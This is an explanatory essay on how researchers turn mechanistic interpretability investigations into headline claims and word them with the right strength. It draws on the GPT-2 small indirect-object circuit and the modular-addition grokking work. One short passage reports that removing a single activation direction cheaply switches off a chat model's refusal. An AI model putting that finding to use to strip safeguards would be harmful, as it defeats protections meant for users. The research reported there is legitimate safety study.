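# Writing up and presenting mechanistic interpretability findings

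## What is a mechanistic interpretability finding, and why is it hard to report?

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Engineers decide how a network such as a language model learns, but they don't specify what it learns, and training produces millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Beyond feeding the network inputs and recording its outputs, researchers try to establish which internal steps produced a given output. A finding is usually a claim that certain parts of one particular model, working in a certain way, are responsible for a certain behaviour. Writing it up means turning months of experiments into something other people can follow, check and use.

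The term "mechanistic interpretability" is newer than much of the work it now covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. They count four meanings in current use. The strictest requires a claim about causes inside the network, a looser one covers any description of a model's internals, and the other two refer to a community of researchers and to interpretability research as a whole. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether authors think they have shown a cause, so a write-up has to state whether they do.

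### The basic terms

Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. It works in layers, each of which adds its results to a running list of numbers at each position in the text. The layers consist mainly of attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at a single position.

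Activations are the numbers a network produces at some internal point while processing an input. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers take to stand for something a human can name, such as the colour blue. Individual neurons would be more convenient units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the concept and make a causal difference to it, which is a fairly demanding condition. Researchers can easily establish the prediction and merely assume the causal effect.

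A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They test this claim by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a part and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure the effect on the output.

Researchers also use two tools to find out what the activations contain. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to collect candidate features without choosing the concepts in advance.

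### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and 124 million parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was tiny by 2022 standards, and the result is now best read as history. It remains useful because other researchers have returned to it so often, including to test its headline score. In autumn 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still used the published groups of heads as a reference circuit, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied the same task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same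 design trained from different random seeds.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time. Part of the task's appeal was that it has a very simple solution, which is to list the names in the sentence, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

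To find out whether GPT-2 small does something like this, they worked backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes a head's influence along one chosen route but not the others. They took the replacement activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. If patching a route made the logit difference fall sharply, the route mattered. They first looked for heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the start of the sentence.

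This search gave them 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three of the classes carry the main procedure:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next class of heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

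Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name mover heads reduce the model's preference for the correct answer; Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. The seventh class, backup name mover heads, came as a surprise. When the team ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because these backup heads took over the copying.

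To test whether the 26 heads were sufficient, the team kept them and replaced the activations of the other heads with averages, again taken over the sentences with three unrelated names. The resulting logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the performance. This is the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces on its own. The 26 heads were not entirely on their own here, since the experiments left the MLP blocks in place. When the team knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all.

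Faithfulness was one of three tests, and not the hardest. To test completeness, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two got worse by similar amounts. They did when the team removed heads at random or a class at a time, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09. By coincidence, that is also 87% of the original logit difference, but here a larger number is worse. To test minimality, the team checked whether every head was needed, and each one had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting.

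The same paper compares the 26-head circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it failed the easier completeness checks that the 26-head circuit passed. Someone going by faithfulness alone would have picked the simpler circuit and missed the backup heads.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction from their explanation. If the model picks out the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating *both* names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead gave 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

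### Why such a finding is hard to write up

The three-step procedure fits in a sentence. The investigation behind it does not, and most of the difficulty of reporting comes from that mismatch.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides the work after choosing a problem into exploring, understanding and distilling. Exploring means gathering information before having a clear hypothesis, and understanding means testing hypotheses until the researcher is convinced. Distilling means reducing the result to a few claims, with evidence that would convince someone else.

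Findings are rarely tidy when they reach the third stage. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), Nanda describes a typical project as a mess of fun results, confusions and remaining mysteries, and says it seldom feels done. The indirect object work had plenty of these. An early version of the ablation averaged over sentences that still contained a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition looked almost irrelevant. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled the name movers they replaced. The team ran out of time for some of the checks they wanted to run on the duplicate token and induction heads. The size of the circuit was also unsettled, with 28 heads in the workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* and 26 in the full paper.

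Authors have to decide which of these things a reader needs, and it isn't always obvious at the time. The backup heads complicate the three-step story, and an editor might have moved them to an appendix. Yet at least one experienced reader, Nanda, now treats them as a contribution in themselves. He cites the paper as an existence proof of self-repair, where some parts of a network make up for the loss of others.

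A finding also usually rests on several kinds of evidence. For example, to support the claim that name mover heads copy names, the team began with pictures of attention patterns, which show where these heads attend. The average attention to the correct name was 0.59. To learn what the heads do with the name, the team plotted attention against how strongly each head pushed the output towards the name, and found a correlation above 0.81. They also tested whether the heads copy names in general, and found the input name among the top five outputs in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They still needed path patching to test whether the heads matter to the sentence at hand. Attention pictures alone give readers an intuition with little support, while patching results alone show that a head matters but not what it does. Nanda thinks the best papers have both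 qualitative and quantitative evidence, and warns that the field's need for qualitative evidence often leads people to neglect careful comparison with strong alternatives.

Findings are also hard to report because the field has few standard methods. In an established experimental science, an author can often just name the procedure. Wang and colleagues had to introduce path patching, define their three criteria and justify their choice of ablation, after finding that setting activations to zero gave noisy results. Nanda recalls the same problem with a paper on reverse-engineering a tiny transformer trained on modular addition, where the researchers had to argue that their kind of evidence should be believed at all. Four years after the indirect object paper, Barez and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately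 and sparsely they reconstruct activations, and circuits by how much behaviour they recover. Circuits may consist of whole attention heads, features or single neurons, which makes them hard to compare with each other. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework as a starting point.

They also worry that the field can end up rewarding explanations that persuade, because researchers often demonstrate that an explanation is understandable and pay less attention to whether it is faithful to the model. If that is right, better writing is not always an improvement, since a clear account of a wrong mechanism will spread further than a muddled one.

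The last difficulty is that, by the end of a project, terms like "S2" (the second mention of the subject) or "head 9.9" feel like ordinary words to the author. Nanda calls this the illusion of transparency, a term from psychology for people's tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking. Elizabeth Newton illustrated it in her doctoral research at Stanford by having one person tap out a well-known song with a finger while another tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners managed only 3%.

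People also overestimate how well their written messages are understood. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, review experiments in which people overrated how well their sarcasm came across by email. In one, the overconfidence disappeared when writers read their message aloud in a tone that contradicted what they meant. In another experiment, people who knew a speaker's intended meaning but only listened did not overestimate how well others would understand, which suggests that the overconfidence comes partly from producing the message, not only from knowing what it means. These studies used short, ambiguous remarks rather than technical papers, and results for speech are mixed. Still, an author who has spent months studying a circuit has far more private context than someone tapping "Happy Birthday", so it would be surprising if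 the author's overconfidence were smaller.

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) use the title phrase for what builds up when researchers leave their ideas half-digested. When an explanation is poor, every reader has to do extra work that the author could have done once. Their remedy is distillation, which they regard as far more than polish. Explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

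## How is a messy investigation reduced to a headline claim?

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends reducing a project to one to three specific claims before drafting anything, which means leaving most of the project out. Nanda is strict about this because he finds that readers rarely take away more than a few sentences of a paper, and if the writer doesn't choose those sentences, readers may forget the part that mattered. The most important of the claims is the headline claim, the one statement that readers should remember and that the rest of the write-up supports.

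### Nanda's procedure

Researchers start by listing everything they have learned, which is easier if they have kept notes. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda suggests keeping a running document of particularly interesting results, since having them in one place makes connections easier to spot.

The researchers then go through the list, ideally with someone from outside the project, and ask how comfortable they would be defending each item as backed by real, positive evidence. This removes a lot of items, because a project produces many hunches that nobody has tested properly.

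Researchers then have to choose the headline from the remaining items. Nanda suggests asking which result would be most exciting to show someone, which seems most important, why anyone should care, and what was hard about the work that perhaps nobody else has done. He also advises showing the findings to another person and asking what interests them most. Researchers often stop noticing that a result is surprising after months of working on it, so their own ranking isn't very reliable.

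To shorten the list further, he recommends explaining the project aloud, planning a talk about it, or giving the notes to a language model and asking for the key points. After each attempt, the authors look for anything missing, superfluous or misleading. If they explain the project to someone, they can check that person's understanding by asking them to repeat it back.

A messy investigation should be reduced to one to three claims, each with a brief reason why it matters and, ideally, one to three key experiments. If there are several claims, they should share a theme. How strongly to word them is a separate decision that depends on the evidence.

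The last step is to look for ways the claim could be wrong. Nanda's most useful question here is how the claim could be false even if the evidence is true, which is different from asking whether the experiments contain mistakes. Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations, with 99% accuracy, whether the user is writing in French. That figure may be correct, but the claim "the model uses this information to choose the language of its reply" could still be false. Researchers should also write down how readers might misunderstand the result or conclude too much from it.

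### When to start writing

Projects seldom feel finished, so waiting for that feeling doesn't work. Nanda's test is whether the researchers have learned something insightful that they could explain clearly to someone else. In his scheme, distillation begins once they are fairly convinced that their main hypotheses are true or false. *How I Think About My Research Process* sets a higher standard for the finished write-up, because readers are more sceptical than the researchers and haven't seen the months of small results that convinced the researchers.

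Nanda typically tells the people he supervises to start writing about a month before a conference deadline. An early draft exposes missing experiments while there is still time to run them, and researchers often report that they only understood their project once they wrote it up. Sometimes they discover that things are much messier than they thought. They may then have to go back to testing hypotheses or even to exploring, which Nanda regards as normal.

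Before researchers write up their findings, Nanda wants them to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, starting with those the claims depend on. Where possible, they should rebuild the experiment from scratch or obtain the same evidence another way, because rerunning the same code will usually reproduce the same mistake.

The indirect object project shows why the second route matters. The team's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, explains how an early version of the ablation misled them about the heads that detect the repeated name. The average activations no longer carried *which* name was repeated, but they still carried the fact that *some* name was, and this was enough to help the model. A headline written at that point might have left out the detection of repeated names, on which the whole procedure depends.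 Repeating the experiment with more sentences of the same kind would not have helped.

Nanda recommends that beginners avoid some of these difficulties by choosing projects with an obvious headline, such as "this method beats the standard one on this measure". Investigations of circuits rarely have such an obvious headline.

### Three headlines for the indirect object circuit

Suppose that Wang and colleagues had followed this procedure in 2022. Their list might have included the following:

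- Three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.
- Four S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They mostly use its position in the sentence, and rely less on which name it is.
- Two negative name mover heads push *against* the correct name.
- When the team ablates the name movers, other heads take over the copying.
- Induction heads, which earlier researchers knew for continuing repeated sequences, here help to locate the repeated name.
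- A circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of the model's performance.
- Repeating both names makes the model err much more often.
- GPT-2 medium, a larger model, also has a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them behave differently.

Some findings are much easier to defend than others. The claim about position has a fairly direct test behind it. Wang and colleagues took the heads that detect the repetition and replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position information was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. The result for GPT-2 medium came from a preliminary look, and the team could only guess why negative heads exist, so neither could support a paper's main claim.

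At least three headlines are still possible.

**"GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects mostly through a circuit of 26 attention heads."** Nearly every other finding on the list fits under this headline, because each class of heads becomes part of one explanation. Readers also learn how the model gets all the way from the sentence to the name. The drawback is that the strangest findings become details, and describing such a neat procedure may make readers think the team understood more than it did.

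This claim also needs the most evidence. Experiments have to show what each class of heads does, that the heads work together as described, and that the circuit performs well without the model's other heads. The comparison with a simpler circuit matters too, because the simpler circuit scored even better on faithfulness.

The 87% could be correct and the headline still misleading, for several reasons. The figure is an average over sentences from 15 templates, and the companion post reports that the logit difference varied a lot between examples, with a standard deviation of about 40%. The team had no good explanation for this variation, but suspected that different templates use somewhat different circuits and that theirs was just the one most active overall. The model's behaviour is also less uniform than it looks. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million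 sentences that fit one family of the original templates and found that it failed for a noticeable fraction of the names, with "Lisa" particularly bad.

A member of the team later tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. In the discussion below *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, he reported that the model kept 50% of its logit difference on average, with enormous variation between examples. When he also restricted the routes through the MLP blocks, it kept 22%. These tests are stricter than the faithfulness test, so the results don't contradict the 87%. But they show that whether the claim of "most of the work" holds depends on how one measures it, and a careful headline would at least name the model and the task.

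**"When researchers disable the heads that copy the answer, other heads in GPT-2 small take over."** This would surprise more readers, and it matters to everyone who uses ablation, because a part may have been doing the job even if removing it has little effect. It also requires far less evidence, since one trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen. The team had one, and had used path patching again after the ablation to find the heads that now affected the output.

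To defend this headline, Wang and colleagues would have had to rule out more mundane explanations. For instance, some of the recovery might come from the negative heads suppressing the answer less, in which case the backup heads would contribute less than the headline implies. Measuring each head's contribution before and after the ablation would separate the two effects. A broader claim, that language models generally compensate for damage, would require testing other tasks and models, and Wang and colleagues explicitly left that question open. They suspected that the compensation resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this. The headline also leaves out the main result, since readers would learn that the copying continues after damage but not how the model chooses which name to copy.

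**"Some attention heads in GPT-2 small consistently push against the right answer."** The evidence for this claim is good, but the interpretation is poor. Removing the information that flows directly from these heads to the output made the correct name *more* likely. In a test of whether heads systematically suppress the names they attend to, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. There were early signs of similar heads in other tasks. But readers would immediately ask why a model would learn to do this, and the team could only speculate that it limits the penalty for confident mistakes. To make this the headline, they would have needed to test that explanation, for example by checking whether the heads are most active when the model is likely to be wrong.

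Wang and colleagues chose the circuit as their headline claim. They presented it alongside two other contributions, the lessons about techniques and the criteria for judging circuits, and described the backup and negative heads in the introduction as insights gained along the way. This seems right, because both of these odd findings fit under a claim about the circuit, which would not have fit under a claim about either of them. The chairs of the conference that reviewed the paper still asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims.

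### What counts as new

The best headline also depends on what readers already believe. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda described the indirect object circuit as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. With so few examples, finding another was informative in itself, especially one this large. A team that found a comparable circuit in GPT-2 small today would need a different headline claim.

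Nanda dislikes the usual idea of novelty, which he thinks rewards shininess. He would rather ask whether a result should change how likely readers think it is that claims they care about are true. By this standard, a rigorous replication of a shaky result, a negative result for a promising hypothesis, and a careful failure to replicate a popular paper are all novel. Applying a method in a standard setting where everyone expects it to work is not very novel, even if nobody has done it before. He admits that many reviewers seem to disagree about replications and negative results.

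Researchers have to state precisely what is new in their work, because outsiders often can't tell. Nanda gives an example from his own research. Earlier researchers had trained a model on the board game Othello and used non-linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. He showed that simpler, linear probes were enough, so he had to avoid taking credit for discovering that the model represents the board at all.

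The other example concerns refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. He and his co-authors found that a single direction in the activations controls it. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions and that further training can remove a model's safeguards. The new findings were that a direction controlled refusal in particular, with larger effects and in more models than earlier attempts had shown, and that removing the direction was a cheap way to switch refusal off.

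### The two claims of the grokking paper

Nanda also analyzes one of his own papers, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), to show how claims relate to evidence. He and his colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

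Networks trained like this undergo what is called grokking. They quickly memorise the training examples but fail on others. Long after their training accuracy has reached 100%, they rather suddenly learn to solve examples they weren't trained on. Here it happened after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The paper's first claim is that the team fully reverse-engineered the trained network. Nanda classifies this as a general claim about a specific model. He thinks the motivation was fairly obvious, but many readers in 2023 would not have known what it meant to recover an algorithm from a network's weights, so the paper had to explain the goal as well as the algorithm.

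The algorithm turns addition into rotation. For a chosen frequency *k*, the network represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It does the same for *b* and then combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

For each possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct answer. With one frequency, though, some wrong answers would score almost as highly. It therefore adds the results for five frequencies, which reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

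Nanda and colleagues support this with four lines of evidence:

- The weights and activations show regular waves throughout the network, which would be unlikely by chance.
- Ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, almost completely describe the map from the MLP neurons to the output. The remaining error is under 0.55% of the map's size.
- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with only one frequency.
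- Removing any of the five frequencies from the output does serious damage, while removing everything else *reduces* the network's error on unseen examples by 70%.

The last result is the hardest to explain away, because one would expect replacing a network with a simplified account of it to reduce performance somewhat. The improvement suggests that the parts left out were mostly noise.

The second claim is that this circuit forms gradually, well before the network appears to grok. It needed a different motivation, which was that grokking had surprised many people and looked sudden. The paper had to explain enough earlier research for newcomers to follow, without devoting too much space to it.

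The evidence comes from two new measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when the researchers keep only the five important frequencies in its output, so it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training examples when they remove those frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so they should survive the removal. If excluded loss rises, the network is depending less on memorisation and more on the circuit.

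The network memorises the data during the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely change. Performance on unseen examples then improves suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. By this point the circuit already exists, and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, is removing the rest of the memorised solution.

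Nanda says the paper was more like two papers that had to fit within one page limit. He says they shared a theme, but the evidence for the second claim also depends on the first, because nobody could have measured restricted or excluded loss without knowing which frequencies the circuit uses. The second claim, in turn, gives readers who don't care about modular addition a reason to read about the algorithm. In the abstract, Nanda and colleagues state both claims in one sentence: it is possible to fully reverse-engineer trained networks, and doing so can be invaluable for understanding how they learn.

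The headline of the grokking work changed between its first write-up and the conference paper. The first title, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), names a method and a phenomenon. The conference title begins with "progress measures", meaning quantities that improve smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Nanda had found the algorithm and both measures but needed help deciding what the paper was about. According to its list of contributions, Jacob Steinhardt suggested the "progress measures" frame, and Lawrence Chan was also invaluable to the framing.

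The new frame connected a result about arithmetic to the broader question of how to anticipate abrupt changes in what AI models can do. It also overstated what the measures could do. The team acknowledged that the measures apply to small networks on one task and don't predict when the jump will occur.

Later research supports the first claim within its original scope, but a headline about how neural networks in general do modular addition would have been wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of trigonometric mechanism in a model that generates images. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other researchers found algorithms without these trigonometric identities in networks that lack attention, and *The Geometric Inductive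 Bias of Grokking* (2026) says only that networks "frequently" use the trigonometric mechanism to add.

Others have also used the second claim. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) adopts the distinction between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and proposes that for modular addition only these two kinds of circuit matter for the loss.

### One idea, or up to three?

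Nicholas Carlini, who works on computer security and machine learning, says in *How to win a best paper award* (2026) that a paper should have exactly one idea, because readers who encounter several will remember none. The paper can include extensions and many supporting experiments, but everything has to connect to that idea. He writes the idea down well before he starts on the paper so that he doesn't lose sight of it.

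In practice, one idea and three related claims differ less than they seem to. Carlini could accept the grokking paper by treating "understanding a network's mechanism reveals hidden progress during training" as its idea and the algorithm as support. He would probably object to the indirect object paper's list of a circuit, techniques and criteria because it is harder to reduce to one sentence.

The larger disagreement is about when to settle on the claim. Carlini often writes his best-case conclusion before doing any research. He imagines that every experiment succeeds, and drops the project if he still couldn't say anything beyond repeating the results. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. If a project works but turns out less important than hoped, he recommends abandoning it as a full paper, though it might still make a workshop paper or a blog post.

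Nanda's list of findings comes at the end of the project, which suits exploratory interpretability better than Carlini's exercise of writing the conclusion first. Nobody at the start of the indirect object project could have written a conclusion about backup heads. Carlini's exercise still seems useful for deciding whether a question is worth months of work, but a researcher who has already written the conclusion may become attached to it.

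David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, teaches a course in which students study a concept inside a model for ten weeks and then learn to write about it. Bau Lab's *Week 11* uses a formula from the vision scientist Ted Adelson, in which the writer states a problem the audience cares about, explains why existing solutions aren't satisfactory, presents a new one and shows why it is better, and then discusses similar techniques used on other problems. For interpretability papers, it adds the question "So what?", meaning why it matters that someone has located a concept in a model.

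Adelson's formula is a good test of the three indirect object headlines. The circuit headline fits the formula, and the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* nearly follows it. Previous researchers had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated ones only in general terms, and the circuit helped to fill that gap. The headline about backup heads also fits, because it addresses a problem that researchers who rely on ablation may not know they have. It is much harder to say what problem the headline about negative heads addresses.

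The formula fits less well when nobody had asked the question a finding answers. An author can usually invent a suitable problem afterwards, but it may not be the one that motivated the work. Nanda's questions about what is exciting or surprising help more here.

Bau Lab also distinguishes two kinds of paper that reviewers find difficult. A "cockroach" is competent but unexciting, and reviewers can't find a reason to reject it. A "puppy with six toes" is fresh and delightful but has an obvious flaw, which makes it easy to reject. A paper about the negative heads would have been a puppy. Carlini agrees that dull papers have an easier time with reviewers, but he advises writing the important paper anyway and making it "maximal", so that no reader finishes it wishing for an obvious further experiment. Bau Lab similarly advises fixing the flaw in a rejected puppy and resubmitting it.

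Bau Lab and Carlini also differ about titles. Bau Lab tells students that the title matters and prefers "What's Wrong with Wavelets?" to "Shiftable Multiscale Transforms". Carlini thinks a good paper's title only has to be accurate, but he treats trouble finding one as a sign that the paper contains more than one idea. Even authors who don't care about titles can therefore write one as a quick check on whether they have reduced the paper to one idea.

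### The temptation of a good story

All this advice encourages researchers to look for a good story, which makes results that contradict the story inconvenient. Researchers don't have to be dishonest to drop them. A paper has to leave out most of what they found, so cutting a contradictory result can feel like cutting any other detail. For example, Wang and colleagues reported the sets of heads that showed the indirect object circuit was incomplete, but they could easily have dismissed these sets as noise because most had no clear interpretation.

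Nanda raises this objection himself and calls it one of the main traps of his approach. He replies that authors should spend a good amount of their time attacking their own narrative. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* tells them to assume their case has a flaw and look for it, to ask experienced researchers to do the same, and to run new experiments when they find a problem. More ambitious claims need more of this scrutiny. Authors should also keep track of which analyses they ran before formulating the claim and which they ran afterwards, since it is easy to find a pattern in results one has already seen.

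Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, doubts that overselling works even as a selfish strategy, because experienced researchers are the hardest to fool and the most worth impressing. He says that he can usually tell when authors exaggerate, and that he thinks much less of a paper if he notices a serious limitation the authors haven't mentioned. He has had only positive reactions to publishing his own negative results.

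The practical part of this reply is stronger than its appeal to self-interest. In the same post, Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough, so experienced readers' disapproval evidently doesn't prevent the problem. He is also unsure whether being open about limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish. An early-career researcher who needs a publication may reasonably worry more about three reviewers than about the field's long-term opinion.

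He also says that telling people to try harder to be sceptical doesn't work very well. A definite routine based on the original list of findings should work better. After choosing the headline, researchers can check whether each finding they left out makes it less likely to be true. If one does, they need to test it, change the claim or report the conflict. They can safely cut findings that are merely irrelevant.

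Even this would not catch every mistake. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Nanda and his co-authors extended the work on modular addition to other mathematical operations. He had worked out the algorithm he expected the networks to use before the team obtained its main evidence, and he felt very confident when the evidence seemed to confirm it. Follow-up research found that the networks were doing something else that involved the same branch of mathematics.

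## How strongly may the claim be worded?

Researchers could introduce the same experiments with "a circuit in GPT-2 small helps it pick the right name" or "language models use this circuit to identify indirect objects." The second claim is broader and more interesting, but nearly all the experiments were on one small model.

### Five grades of claim

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* distinguishes five kinds of claim, which need different amounts of evidence:

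- An **existence proof** is a claim that something happens at least once, such as the self-repair in the indirect object circuit.
- A **systematic claim** is that something generally happens across a wide range of contexts.
- A **hedged claim** is that there is compelling, suggestive or merely tentative evidence for something.
- A **narrow claim** covers specific situations and a specific goal, such as "this method is best for these two tasks if you care about speed".
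- A **guarantee** is a claim that something is always true. Nanda lists it only for completeness, since he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

Stronger claims usually make more interesting papers, which is why people overclaim. When Nanda reads a bold claim, he assumes it is false and looks for possible flaws. If he finds one that the authors haven't checked, he generally moves on to something else.

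The grades combine how widely a claim applies with how confident its authors are. Authors can adjust these separately, and a narrow claim often deserves more confidence than a systematic one. But neither adjustment helps if the evidence is of the wrong kind. For example, a probe alone can't support the claim that a model uses a property, even with a hedge such as "there is suggestive evidence that."

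### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually pictured as the rungs of a ladder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) applies this ladder to the wording of interpretability papers. Its rule is that evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

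On the rung of association, researchers ask whether two things go together. For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, they may write that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could hold another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

At the level of intervention, researchers change something inside the model and measure the average effect. For example, they might steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, and find that it refuses more often. This supports the claim that adding the direction changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new attempts to trick the model.

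Counterfactual questions concern a single case. For example, if a prompt tricked the model into complying, would a particular change to its activations have made it refuse?

The table gives the main methods and verbs that Joshi and colleagues assign to each rung.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, pictures of attention, records of which features are active | correlates with, predicts, is decodable from, activates on |
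| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | affects, mediates, is sufficient for |
| Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | encodes, represents, computes, performs, stores, controls, "the circuit" |

The bottom row contains many of the verbs that interpretability researchers favour. After training a probe, a researcher can easily write "the model encodes the user's language in layer 10", which is two levels too strong on this scale.

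The top rung is harder to apply to a neural network than to a patient. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same person, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an attention head. Joshi and colleagues think this answers a counterfactual question only if the researcher also specifies what stays fixed. In GPT-2 small, which has backup heads, removing the name mover heads hardly hurts performance if the other heads are free to react, but would presumably do much more damage if the researcher froze those other heads at their original values. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual as open, so authors can't always be sure which of the two upper rungs they have reached.

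### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

A high faithfulness score can show that a set of heads is enough for a behaviour, but another set might also be enough. "A circuit" means only that one exists, whereas "the circuit" suggests that there are no others. To justify "the", researchers would have to rule out the alternatives, or at least say which kinds they ruled out.

Wang and colleagues chose a well-worded subtitle, "a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small". It uses "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" and names both the task and the model. Once a paper has introduced a circuit, the next sentence usually has to call it "the circuit", so the choice of article matters most where the claim first appears, in the title, the abstract or a heading.

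Researchers also disagree about the word "necessary". Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual claim that an ordinary ablation can't fully support, because the model might have produced the behaviour some other way. Many researchers use it more loosely, for any part whose removal reliably damages the behaviour. Writing "removing these heads lowers accuracy by 40%" avoids the dispute and tells the reader how large the effect is.

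### One sentence, reworded for each rung

Consider this overstated sentence about the indirect object circuit:

*Language models find the indirect object with the name mover circuit, which encodes who receives what.*

The evidence is mostly about one model, and the word "the" implies that no other circuit could perform the task. "Encodes who receives what" is worse, because none of the procedure's three steps involves receiving.

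At the level of association, Wang and colleagues could have written:

*In GPT-2 small, the more a name mover head attends to a name, the more it pushes the output towards that name.*

They measured this correlation directly, and the sentence doesn't imply that the heads matter to the final answer.

For a claim about intervention, the ablation results support something like this:

*When we replace the activations of all but 26 attention heads with averages, GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates.*

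A counterfactual version would have to be about a particular sentence:

*Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small would have preferred "John" if the S-inhibition heads had signalled the other position.*

The team swapped position signals in this way and found a large average effect. To defend the counterfactual, they would need to report the result for this sentence and specify the later heads whose outputs could change in response to the swap.

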